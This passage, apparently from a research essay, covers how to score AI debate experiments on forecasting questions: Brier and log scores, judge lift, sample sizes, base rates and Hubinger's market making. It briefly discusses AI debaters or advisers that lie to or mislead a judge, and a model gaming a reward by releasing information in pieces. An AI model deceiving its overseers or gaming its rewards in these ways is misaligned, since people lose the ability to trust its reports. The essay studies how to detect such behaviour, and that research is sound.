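Experimenters don't have to make models defend assigned answers. Elasky and colleagues let one model propose an answer and a critic agree or disagree with it. On a forecasting question, the proposer would give a probability and the critic would say whether it was too high, too low or about right. In their coding and logic experiments, rebuttals after the critic's opening statement had no measurable effect on the judge. That may not hold for forecasting, where the proposer would have reason to answer a claim that 70% is too high.

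### Share of correct choices

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured the judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model. To apply this measure to forecasts, the experimenter treats any verdict above 50% as a choice of YES and counts how many verdicts match the outcomes.

The share of correct choices is easy to understand but discards most of the information in a forecast, since verdicts of 51% and 99% both count as YES. Suppose a judge starts at 95%, the evidence supports 70%, and a good debate brings the judge down to 70%. The judge picks YES both before and after the debate, so the score doesn't change. Correcting overconfidence is one of the most useful things a debate could do for a forecaster, and this measure can't detect it in cases like this.

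Accuracy can also favour a judge who defaults to one verdict, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 as their main measure instead. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge does on correct answers and on incorrect ones. The same problem arises on forecasting questions if most of them resolve NO, so the comparison with a constant forecast matters there as well.

Khan and colleagues also rated their debaters with Elo, the system used to rank chess players, based on how often each debater won. These ratings measure persuasiveness and don't depend on which answer is correct, so they can be calculated on the day of the debate. The researchers found that debaters had an advantage when they argued for the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. To look for the same pattern in forecasting debates, an experimenter would have to wait for the questions to resolve.

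### Why the Brier score rewards an honest probability

The judge's probability keeps the information that a bare choice loses, provided that the scoring rule gives the judge a reason to state it honestly. Suppose the chance of the event, given the evidence, is *q* and the judge says *p*. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right comes from the event's uncertainty, and the judge can't change it. The second is the penalty for saying something other than *q*, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A judge who believes the chance is 65% therefore expects the best score by saying 65%.

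Some rules that look just as sensible don't have this property. Suppose an experimenter scores the distance between *p* and the outcome without squaring it. A judge who believes 65% and reports 65% expects a distance of 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455. Reporting 100% lowers that to 0.35, so judges learn to claim certainty. If the experimenter rewards only correct choices, a judge who believes 65% expects the same reward for saying 51%, 65% or 100%.

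A judge's average Brier score can improve because the judge becomes better calibrated, so that events given a 65% chance happen about 65% of the time, or because the judge gets better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Allan Murphy separated these two components in 1973, along with a third for how uncertain the events were to begin with, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses his method to evaluate AI forecasters. Experimenters should report the components separately because debate could easily improve one and worsen the other. For example, a judge who has just heard two confident advocates might get better at telling which events are likelier but give probabilities that are too extreme.

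### The log score

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened. Higher is better, and a perfect score is zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) lists cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, beside the Brier score as a rule that rewards stating one's true belief.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A judge who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen gets −3.32 in base-2 logarithms, and one who gives 99% gets −6.64. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98. A judge who says 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, and so does their average, however good their other forecasts are. Such a heavy penalty makes sense if false certainty would be disastrous. In a small experiment, it lets one overconfident verdict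 decide the result, so the Brier score is the safer choice there, perhaps with the log score reported beside it.

Michael and colleagues combined the log score with a charge for the judge's time:

judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge chose to continue)

Each extra round lowers the judge's score by 0.05, so a judge should ask for one only if it is likely to improve the verdict by more than that. Only the judge was penalized, because a debater who expected to lose and was penalized for each round might make worse arguments to finish sooner. The penalty suits forecasting because a debate about the future can always go on longer.

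### Judge lift, worked through for one debate

In the earlier example, the judge moves from 0.40 to 0.65. The same debate gives a judge lift of +0.2375 if the event happens and −0.2625 if it doesn't.

Now suppose the true chance was 65%. The expected lift is 0.65 × 0.2375 − 0.35 × 0.2625 = 0.0625. The formula for the expected score gives the same answer faster. The judge started 0.25 away from the true chance and ended on it, so the expected lift is 0.25² = 0.0625.

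| Measure | Change if the event happens | Change if it doesn't | Expected change if the true chance is 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | +1 | −1 | +0.30 |
| Brier score (improvement) | +0.2375 | −0.2625 | +0.0625 |
| Log score, base 2 | +0.70 | −0.78 | +0.18 |

Under Michael and colleagues' rule, a judge who continued for three extra rounds would lose 0.15, leaving an expected gain of only about 0.03.

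A debate can improve the judge's forecast without making it exactly right. If the true chance is *q*, the expected lift for this judge, who moved from 40% to 65%, is 0.5*q* − 0.2625. That is positive whenever *q* is above 52.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If the true chance was 80%, the judge's final forecast was still too low, but the expected lift is 0.1375. If it was 40%, the debate moved the judge away from the correct forecast, and the expected lift is −0.0625.

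In any one debate, though, the experimenter sees either +0.2375 or −0.2625, both far larger than the expected gain of 0.0625.

Experimenters can measure lift against the same judge's earlier forecast or against the forecast of another judge who saw no debate. Using the same judge removes differences between people, but someone who has just written down 40% may be reluctant to move far from it. Using a separate judge avoids that problem, but the two may differ in skill, so this design needs more judges. The judge who sees no debate should also get as much time to think as the one who does. Otherwise, some of the apparent lift may come from the extra time spent on the question.

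### The agent score difference

Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong target for safety research. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI adviser picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Today's models mostly tell the truth (Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side over 90% of the time on a sample of maths problems), so this judge would be very accurate. But the protocol offers no protection, because the judge would believe a lying adviser too.

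Their agent score difference tests for this by running the protocol once for each answer. In its logarithmic form it is

agent score difference = log(*p*ₜ) − log(*p*_f)

where *p*ₜ is the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and *p*_f is the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing the AI argue for that. If the truthful AI gets 0.8 and the lying one gets 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, since the judge believes either answer completely. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, the two runs produce the same transcript, so one verdict supplies both probabilities.

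The method was tested on 100 grade-school maths problems with GPT-4o-mini, now an old and weak model, as the judge. A version based on the Brier score, with a maximum of 2, gave 1.37 to 1.42 for debate, 1.24 for a judge with no help, and 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. Debate was only slightly better than no help, and consultancy was much worse.

On a forecasting question, the experimenter can run a consultant for each side and record which one was "true" when the question resolves. Suppose the YES consultant persuades one judge to give YES 80%, and the NO consultant persuades another judge to give NO 60%. The Brier version of the difference is twice the gap between these two probabilities, so it is +0.4 if the event happens and −0.4 if it doesn't.

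On forecasting questions, "true" means only that the debater's side turned out to be right. A debater who argues NO on an event with a 70% chance will get that label 30% of the time, without having been any more honest than the opponent. The difference also doesn't reward the judge for giving honest probabilities, even though it is calculated from Brier scores. If the true chance is 65%, a judge in a simultaneous debate who says 65% produces an average difference of 0.18, while one who says 95% produces 0.54. The second judge is less accurate and has a worse expected Brier score, 0.3175 against 0.2275. This hardly matters for maths problems, where the ideal verdict is certainty in the right answer. But an experimenter who used the measure to choose between forecasting protocols would tend to choose the ones that make judges overconfident.

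In a forecasting test, the judge's Brier score should therefore decide whether the verdicts are good, with the agent score difference reported beside it.

### Scoring against the judge's later belief

All of these measures compare the verdict with what happened in the world. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a variant of debate that compares a forecast with what the judge will eventually believe. For a yes-or-no question, it works like this:

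1. A model called the market maker predicts the probability that a human judge will give to YES at the end of the procedure.
2. A second model writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The market maker sees the argument and predicts again.
4. The cycle repeats until the prediction stops changing.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, and training rewards the market maker for having predicted it.

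The name comes from an analogy with trading. Someone who could influence an event would buy shares in an outcome, make that outcome more likely and profit as the price rose. If the price is stable even with such traders present, it must already reflect everything they could do. Here the event is the judge's opinion, which is influenced by arguments. Developers would then use the market maker by itself to predict what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument.

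The second model has to optimize only the reward for its current argument. Otherwise it could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger traces this problem to Katja Grace's earlier idea of paying a liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano eventually judged that idea unworkable for the same reason.

Market making doesn't depend on the event's outcome, so it can be used immediately, even on questions that will never resolve. But a commenter on the post pointed out that a judge who has stopped changing their mind may still be wrong. If the market maker predicts 65% and the judge ends at 65%, the prediction is perfect, even if the event had a 20% chance and the same bad argument convinced both of them. Hubinger accepts that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones, and hopes that letting the second model question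 earlier versions of itself would expose the lies.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with language models. One copy of a model stated a probability and another copy argued against it, repeating this until the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or the first copy had stated ten. Accuracy against known answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by an average of 2.7 points for GPT models, 5.0 for Llama models and 6.1 for Qwen models. The Qwen models gained 10 points on a test of judgments about justice, while the GPT and Llama models lost about 1 point each. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, and suggest that debate's win-or-lose format discards partial information.

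Their experiment leaves out the main part of Hubinger's idea, because the market maker revised its own opinion and had no separate judge to predict. They also assumed that both copies acted in good faith, although the arguing copy's task was to change the other's mind as much as it could. The stopping rule is also too loose for forecasting. A model whose forecast went from 40% to 50% to 60% would count as settled, even though the forecast was rising steadily.

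ForecastBench (Karger et al.) falls between the two kinds of scoring. It scores forecasts on market questions against the crowd's latest probability until the question resolves, and then against the outcome. The crowd's probability is still an opinion, but it is more independent of the debate than the judge's own later opinion.

Forecasting questions could directly test Hubinger's assumption that a settled belief is a good one. An experimenter could hold market-making sessions on open questions, record the market maker's prediction and the judge's final probability, and wait for the questions to resolve. If judges whose opinions had settled got no better Brier scores than judges who were still changing their minds, stability would be a poor proxy for truth.

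## Outcome noise and the number of questions needed

Comparing two groups of judges by their average Brier scores only works with enough questions. Outcome noise is the part of a score that comes from chance in how events turned out rather than from the quality of the verdict. On a single question, this noise is usually much larger than the effect of the debate, as in the earlier example.

Outcomes are noisy because each question resolves only once, and the experimenter never sees the underlying probability. Bosse and colleagues note that evaluating forecasts requires far more data than evaluating tasks with definite answers, because it takes outcomes on many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%.

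Even a judge who knew every probability exactly would score well short of perfect. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, imagines 100 questions whose true chances run from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points. Perfect forecasts on this set have an expected Brier score of 0.1675, all from what he calls "irreducible randomness".

### The ceiling on correct verdicts

Suppose a judge forecasts 100 events that each have a 70% chance of happening. A perfect judge says 70% every time, which counts as choosing YES. About 70 of the events happen, so the judge is right about 70% of the time, and no debate could raise that figure in expectation. The experimenter records the other 30 or so verdicts as belief in a falsehood, although the judge made no mistake.

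The highest accuracy a judge can expect on a question is the chance that the event happens or the chance that it doesn't, whichever is larger. This limit averages 75% on Aldous's set, so a judge who scored 75% there would have done as well as possible. The same score on questions about a short story would mean that one verdict in four was a real error. Experimenters can't correct for the limit exactly because they don't know the true chances. They could raise it by choosing near-certain events, but debate would add little on those questions.

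The same problem distorts any measured rate of persuasion towards false conclusions. On settled claims, an experimenter can count the judges who started with the right answer and gave it up, as Rahman and colleagues did. On forecasting questions, suppose judges start at 40% and an honest debate moves them to 70%, the true chance. In about 30 of every 100 such debates the event doesn't happen, and the experimenter would count those judges as having moved from the right answer to the wrong one, even though nobody misled them.

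Now suppose that in some debates a misleading debater instead moves the judge from 70% down to 40%. The experimenter would record 70% of those as persuasion towards a falsehood and the other 30% as persuasion towards the truth. If a share *s* of all debates mislead the judge, then

recorded rate of false persuasion = 0.3(1 − *s*) + 0.7*s* = 0.3 + 0.4*s*

A protocol that never misleads anyone is recorded as persuading judges of falsehoods in 30% of debates, and one that misleads in a tenth of debates is recorded at 34%. A reported rate of 34% would therefore be almost meaningless on its own. Comparing two protocols on the same questions still ranks them correctly on average, but a ten-point difference in how often they mislead shrinks to four points in the recorded rates. Settled claims are a much more efficient way to measure manipulation.

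### How many questions it takes to detect a judge lift

Let *q* be the true chance of an event, as before, and *o* the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose the judge starts at *q* − *d*, so their first forecast is too low by *d*, and the debate brings them exactly to *q*. The improvement in their Brier score is

(*q* − *d* − *o*)² − (*q* − *o*)² = *d*² + 2*d*(*o* − *q*)

The first term on the right, *d*², is the gain from the debate. The second is outcome noise, which can be large on any one question but averages zero over many, because the outcome equals *q* on average. A yes-or-no outcome has variance *q*(1 − *q*), so the noise has variance 4*d*²*q*(1 − *q*). MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, derives the same expression for the difference between any two forecasters' scores. If the judge starts too high instead of too low, the gain and the variance are unchanged.

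With *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, the expected gain is 0.01 and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.098, nearly ten times as large. Averaging over *n* questions divides the standard deviation by √*n*. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet both standards, the expected gain has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula for tests of language models:

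*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / (expected gain)²

Putting in the variance and the gain from above,

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 4*d*²*q*(1 − *q*) / *d*⁴ = 7.84 × 4*q*(1 − *q*) / *d*²

| Judge's starting error (*d*) | Expected gain in Brier score | Questions needed if *q* = 0.6 | Questions needed if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | about 3,000 | about 1,130 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | about 750 | about 280 |
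| 20 points | 0.04 | about 190 | about 70 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | about 85 | about 30 |

Halving the starting error quadruples the number of questions needed. With *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, an experiment with only 100 questions would detect the lift about one time in six.

Real improvements are often small enough to fall at the difficult end of this table. When Bosse and colleagues had AI forecasters break each question into smaller ones, the average Brier score fell from 0.141 to 0.132. A debate would produce the same gain of 0.009 by removing an error of slightly under ten percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* put superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) at 0.086 on ForecastBench and the best AI systems at 0.103, a gap of only 0.017.

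Simulations are consistent with the algebra. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* compared a perfect forecaster with others whose forecasts had random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that some early studies of AI forecasters drew strong conclusions from samples too small to support them. A debate experiment could easily have the same problem, since each question requires a full debate and a judge's time.

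### What the calculation assumes

The figures in the table rest on these assumptions:

- Every question has the same true chance, and the judge starts with the same size of error on each.
- The debate brings the judge exactly to the true chance.
- The questions are independent of one another.
- Every question resolves correctly.
- There are enough questions for the average lift to follow a bell curve.

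The first assumption matters least. If the starting error varies, its root mean square can stand in for *d* as a rough guide.

The second assumption strongly affects the number of questions needed. With *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, if the debate moves the judge only half the distance to the true chance, the expected gain falls by a quarter, but the noise halves because it is proportional to how far the judge moved. The experimenter then needs about 330 questions instead of 750. If the debate moves the judge one and a half times the distance, the expected gain is the same as for the half-way move, but the noise is three times as large, so the number needed rises to about 3,000. The benefits of a protocol that produces extreme verdicts would therefore be hard to detect.

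Real debates will leave the judge short of the true chance on some questions and past it on others. If half leave the judge five points short and half five points past, the experimenter needs about 1,670 questions, more than twice the figure in the table.

Counting correct choices, which Aldous calls "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters, usually takes more questions than Brier scoring. If every debate moved the judge from 40% to 60% on events with a 60% chance, both measures would take about 190 questions, because every choice would switch from NO to YES. But if half the judges instead started at 80% and came down to 60%, their choices would stay YES and their improvement would not affect accuracy. Detecting a change in accuracy would then take about 380 questions, while detecting a change in Brier score would still take about 190.

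### Many judges, one outcome

Recruiting more judges is easier than finding more questions, so an experimenter might have ten people judge a debate on each of 75 questions and report 750 verdicts. These verdicts provide much less information than verdicts on 750 different questions would, because all ten judges on a question are scored against the same outcome. If the evidence made that outcome unlikely, every judge who followed the evidence scores poorly.

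If the ten judges on each question move together, the experiment has only 75 independent results. With *q* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.1, its chance of detecting the lift is about 14%, not 80%. Treating the 750 verdicts as independent also makes the calculated standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about three. If debates moved judges by ten points without making them any more accurate, the experimenter would still find a statistically significant gain or loss in accuracy more than half the time.

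Miller found the same mistake in ordinary AI benchmarks, which often include several questions about one passage. On a reading-comprehension test called DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. He corrects the mistake with clustered standard errors, which account for related results within a group. In a forecasting experiment, all verdicts on the same question belong in one cluster. If Rahman and colleagues' 121 claims had been forecasting questions, their 448 debates would have had at most 121 independent outcomes.

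Extra judges are still useful for showing how far a typical judge moves and whether people react differently to the same transcript. Repeating the debate with new transcripts averages out luck in what the debaters happened to say, but neither extra judges nor extra transcripts reduce outcome noise.

The outcomes of different questions can also depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in September 2024 forecasting American politics in 2025. Many of those questions depend on who wins the presidential election, so a forecaster who assumes one winner will look very skilled half the time. The paper also gives a toy model in which a hidden coin toss affects a group of other coins. If the hidden coin lands heads, each of the others has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third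 chance. The honest forecast for each coin is 50%, but a forecaster who correctly guesses how the hidden coin landed will beat the honest forecaster over a long enough series.

These coins are only weakly related, with a correlation of 1/9 between any two. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of questions as

*n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)*r*)

where *g* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten coins, 750 questions are worth 375. This assumes that the debates move the judge in the same direction throughout each group. If some debates push towards heads and others towards tails, the shared luck partly cancels, but an experimenter shouldn't count on that.

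Automatic question writers can unintentionally produce groups of related questions. Of the 1,499 questions in Bosse and colleagues' set, 121 were about diplomacy over the Gaza war and 61 about oversight of Iran's nuclear programme. Very few pairs were near-duplicates, but a single ceasefire could still affect dozens of answers. An experimenter can cluster questions by underlying event when calculating standard errors. They can also spread the debates over several periods, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, so that one election or war doesn't decide the result.

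### Comparing protocols on the same questions

Comparing two protocols on the same questions greatly reduces the effect of outcome noise. If every event has a 70% chance, and judges forecast 70% after debate and 80% after consultancy, the expected gap between the protocols' Brier scores is 0.01. Detecting that gap takes about 660 questions if both protocols get the same ones, but about 8,560 per protocol if each gets its own, because one set of events may turn out more favourably than the other. With shared questions, an event that doesn't happen worsens both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the noise.

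Miller calls this kind of pairing a "free" reduction in variance. In his example with ordinary benchmarks, it removes a third of the variance. Here it removes over 90%, because both verdicts are scored against the same outcome. Differences between the judges for each protocol add some noise back.

ForecastBench compares superforecasters with AI systems without pairing. The superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, and AI systems have since answered entirely different ones, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison.) The benchmark therefore adjusts for how hard each question was. According to a forum post called *The copier line*, it measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price, and the superforecasters' score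 on market questions is based on only 57 of them. A debate experiment can avoid the adjustment by giving every protocol the same questions.

The experimenter doesn't need to know the true chances to make this comparison. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, prove that the difference between two forecasters' average scores is an unbiased estimate of how much closer one of them was to the true chances, in squared distance. The size of the noise does depend on those chances, but *q*(1 − *q*) can never exceed 1/4, which gives a simple upper limit:

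standard error of the difference ≤ δ / √*n*

where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the two verdicts on a question. If debate and consultancy verdicts on 100 independent questions typically differ by ten points, the standard error is at most 0.01, and a gap of more than about 0.02 would be convincing. But if debate leaves judges exactly at the true chance, the expected gap is only 0.01. An experimenter can calculate all this on the day the debates end, before any question resolves, and hold more debates if the test is too weak.

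Trying many protocols and keeping the one with the best score is riskier. Aldous simulated 300 forecasters, with typical errors ranging from zero to 30 points, who all answered the same 100 questions. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the best forecasters never won. Their forecasts were nearly identical, so their scores were too, while a few less accurate forecasters happened to err in the direction of the outcomes. The simulation assumes independent errors. Protocols that use the same models and evidence would tend to err together, so the effect would probably be weaker for them. Still, an experimenter who picks a winner from twenty versions of debate should test it again on new questions.

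### Wrong resolutions

Some questions resolve incorrectly, because a source was wrong or someone misread the rules. Suppose this happens at a rate *e*, whatever the question and whichever way it should have resolved. A judge whose true accuracy is *a* then has a recorded accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

The error rate *e* adds the same amount to every protocol's measured accuracy and multiplies any difference between protocols by 1 − 2*e*. With 5% errors, close to the 4.9% that Bosse and colleagues estimated for their automatic resolver, 90% of the difference remains. A ten-point advantage for debate would appear as nine points, and the experimenter would need about 23% more questions to detect it.

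Resolution errors affect Brier scores less evenly. They pull the recorded frequency of every kind of event towards 50%, which penalizes confident forecasts even when they are right. If an event has a 90% chance and debate raises a judge's forecast from 80% to 90%, the expected improvement in the score is 0.01 with perfect resolutions but only 0.002 with 5% errors. If debate instead lowers an overconfident judge's forecast from 100% to 90%, the same errors increase the expected improvement from 0.01 to 0.018. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that debate is good at reducing overconfidence but poor at strengthening justified beliefs.

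Randomly misrecorded outcomes also distort the logarithmic score. Paleka and colleagues show that a forecaster can improve their expected log score under these errors by avoiding forecasts near 0% or 100%. In their model, which assumes all true probabilities are equally common, a forecaster facing a 5% error rate does best by keeping forecasts between about 9% and 91%.

If the experimenter knows the error rate, they can correct for it. *Replication Markets (2020)* describes a corrected score that equals the true Brier score on average. When errors are equally likely in both directions, the correction takes this form:

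corrected score = [(1 − *e*) × score against the recorded outcome − *e* × score against the opposite outcome] / (1 − 2*e*)

Estimating *e* requires carefully checking a random sample of resolutions. The correction removes the bias but makes individual scores more variable, so it doesn't reduce the number of questions needed.

### Scoring against the crowd instead

Because outcomes are noisy, an experimenter could instead measure how much closer the debate brought the judge's verdict to a steadier benchmark, such as a market's price or the average of several strong forecasters.

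Scoring the judge against the crowd's probability, *c*, instead of the outcome can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. The judge's measured improvement becomes *d*² + 2*d*(*c* − *q*), the same expression as before with *c* in place of the outcome. When the true chance is 60%, the outcome is always 40 or 60 points away from it, whereas a good crowd might be off by ten. If the crowd's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of ten points, about 30 questions would be enough to detect an improvement that takes 750 questions to detect when scoring against outcomes.

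Some evidence also comes from real forecasts. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) scored forecasters in a geopolitical tournament against a stand-in for the outcome, and found the method competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) reports that scores computed without the outcomes roughly matched the true Brier scores of over 1,000 people who forecast more than 100 geopolitical events.

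A market's closing price reflects everything that happened after the debate, so scoring against it can bring back nearly all the outcome noise. For example, a contract on a rate cut may trade at 98 cents shortly before the central bank announces its decision. A price from the day of the debate avoids this problem, but it depends entirely on what traders believed that day.

Using either price as the target assumes that the crowd was right. Suppose the crowd says 60%, the true chance is 75%, and the debaters find a consideration that everyone else has missed. The judge moves from 60% to 75%, which is a real expected gain of 0.0225, but the experimenter records a loss of the same size. Such a test can show that debate brings a judge up to the crowd's level, but never that it takes the judge beyond it. This is a serious limitation because debate is meant for questions where no such reliable crowd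 exists.

The crowd's errors may also resemble the judge's, because both read the same news. For example, a debate might move the judge from 50% to the true chance of 60% when the crowd's forecast is 55%. Scored against the crowd, the debate appears to achieve nothing, because the judge has gone from five points below the crowd to five points above it. Adding more questions with the same shared bias doesn't help.

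A crowd target is also easy to game. Paleka and colleagues point out that an AI forecaster can match it perfectly by looking up the market price. In a debate, one side only has to quote the price and the judge only has to believe it. The experiment would then measure deference to markets. Scoring against outcomes also rewards a judge for copying a good price, but it rewards improving on that price as well.

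Judges may try just as hard when they are rewarded for matching skilled forecasters instead of outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth (2024)* reviews an experiment in which some people earned rewards for matching superforecasters' predictions and others for matching outcomes. The first group was slightly but not significantly less accurate, and it spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the second. According to the review, participants may have treated the superforecasters as a close proxy for the truth. They might have tried less hard if they had thought the target was unreliable.

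Like ForecastBench (2025), a debate experiment could use both the crowd and the outcome as targets. On any question, the lift measured against the outcome minus the lift measured against the crowd equals

2 × (final verdict − starting forecast) × (*o* − *c*)

The average of this quantity is positive if debates tend to move judges toward outcomes the crowd had underrated, so it directly measures whether debate adds information the crowd lacked. The quantity also contains all the outcome noise, which means that estimating its average takes hundreds of resolved questions.

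## Base rates and the judge's starting belief

A market price is a hard benchmark for a debate to beat. A much easier one is a forecaster who gives every question the same probability. This forecaster can still score surprisingly well because most forecasting questions resolve NO.

### How often questions resolve YES

The imbalance is largest on Polymarket. The platform's own accuracy page showed a split of 73.3% NO and 26.7% YES, according to an April 2026 Protos news article, *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*. Kalshi looks more even. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) found that 42.3% of 1,531 Kalshi questions resolved YES, after keeping at most two from each recurring series.

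*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sampled questions from Manifold, a play-money market where users write their own questions. Among 6,272 questions about events outside the writer's own life, 41.9% resolved YES. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) used a prediction market for Google employees, where 37% of questions resolved YES. The figures for Metaculus are old and rough. In a forum comment, Dubrawski quotes Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the platform, who put the historical average at about 30% but had counted 54% over the previous four months.

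| Platform | Source of the count | Share resolving YES | Brier score of a constant forecast at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all markets | Protos | 26.7% | 0.196 |
| Metaculus, historical average | Dubrawski | about 30% | 0.21 |
| Google's internal market | Pratt and colleagues | 37% | 0.234 |
| Manifold, outside events | Chen and colleagues | 41.9% | 0.243 |
| Kalshi, at most two per series | Nel | 42.3% | 0.244 |

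Pratt and colleagues suggest that NO is more common because a question must name an exact condition and a deadline, and exact conditions are hard to meet. Splitting one event into many questions can also make NO more common. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become Pope. One question resolves YES and 99 resolve NO. Nel's limit of two questions per series removes some of this repetition, which may explain part of the gap between Kalshi and Polymarket.

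The base rate also varies by topic. In a sample of 300 of the Kalshi questions, 21% of the election questions resolved YES, compared with 60% of the company questions.

### What a constant forecast scores

Suppose a share *b* of the questions resolve YES, and a forecaster says *b* every time. The average Brier score is

*b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*)

If the base rate *b* is 0.2, a forecaster who answers 20% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.16 without reading any of them. A judge who scores 0.16 after a debate on these questions has done no better, even though the score looks good next to the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

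The Brier skill score corrects for this. It is one minus the ratio of the judge's Brier score to *b*(1 − *b*), so a judge that does no better than always forecasting *b* gets zero. A Brier score of 0.15 gives a skill score of 6% if a fifth of the questions resolve YES, and 40% if half of them do.

Average Brier scores therefore can't be compared across experiments with different questions. Even within one experiment, questions near 50% affect the average more. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 coin-toss questions mixed with 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but has no insight into the coin tosses averages 0.125. Another, who has no insight into the rare events but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and appears better. A debate protocol that was excellent at spotting rare events would barely improve its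 average score, because it could gain at most 0.0475 per 5% question on average.

### The September 2026 Polymarket study

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) compared language models with a constant forecast. They sampled 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets, covering topics from crypto to weather. Six models gave a probability for each question from its wording alone, without web search or the market price. The main comparison uses the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025. The constant forecast was the share of those questions that resolved YES, and its score of 0.216 implies that this share was about 32%.

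| Forecaster | Brier score | Improvement on the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Constant forecast | 0.216 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The four Claude models scored 11% to 15% better than the constant. Opus 4.6 scored slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. The Claude models tended to make their largest errors on the same questions, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the models were all hedging towards the base rate.

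These results are a poor guide to the best AI forecasters, because the models couldn't look anything up and stronger ones were available by September 2026. Three of the four Claude models also have training cutoffs later than 30 June 2025, so they may have seen some of the outcomes, although the one with an earlier cutoff, Opus 4.1, scored best. The study does show that a fairly capable model working from the question alone scores close to a constant forecast. If a judge scores 0.19 on these questions, most of its improvement over the chance score of 0.25 comes from the base rate.

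Nel's results on the 300 Kalshi questions look worse for the models. Always saying 40%, the base rate in that sample, scores 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, and the other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433. GPT-5.2 had the worst score, probably more because of a misunderstanding about what its number meant than because of poor forecasting. It gave only one forecast below 50%, yet 65% of its yes-or-no answers were right on questions that mostly resolved NO. It must often have answered NO and then stated its confidence in that answer, which Nel's scoring treated as a probability of YES. Anyone who records a judge's verdict as a number should check for the same confusion.

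### False balance

In most debate experiments, each side is right half the time by design, so a judge who knows nothing else should start at 50%. On Polymarket questions, a judge who starts at 50% scores 0.054 worse than the constant forecast before the debate begins.

Giving both debaters equal time may keep the judge near 50%. Journalists call it "false balance" when coverage gives a weak position as much space as a strong one, so that the two look equally well supported. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the judge starts there. One debater makes the best case for YES, the other does the same for NO, and the judge ends at 30%. The expected Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.13, an increase of (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.04. The experimenter could easily miss this, because 0.13 is still far below the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score, and the judge still picks NO.

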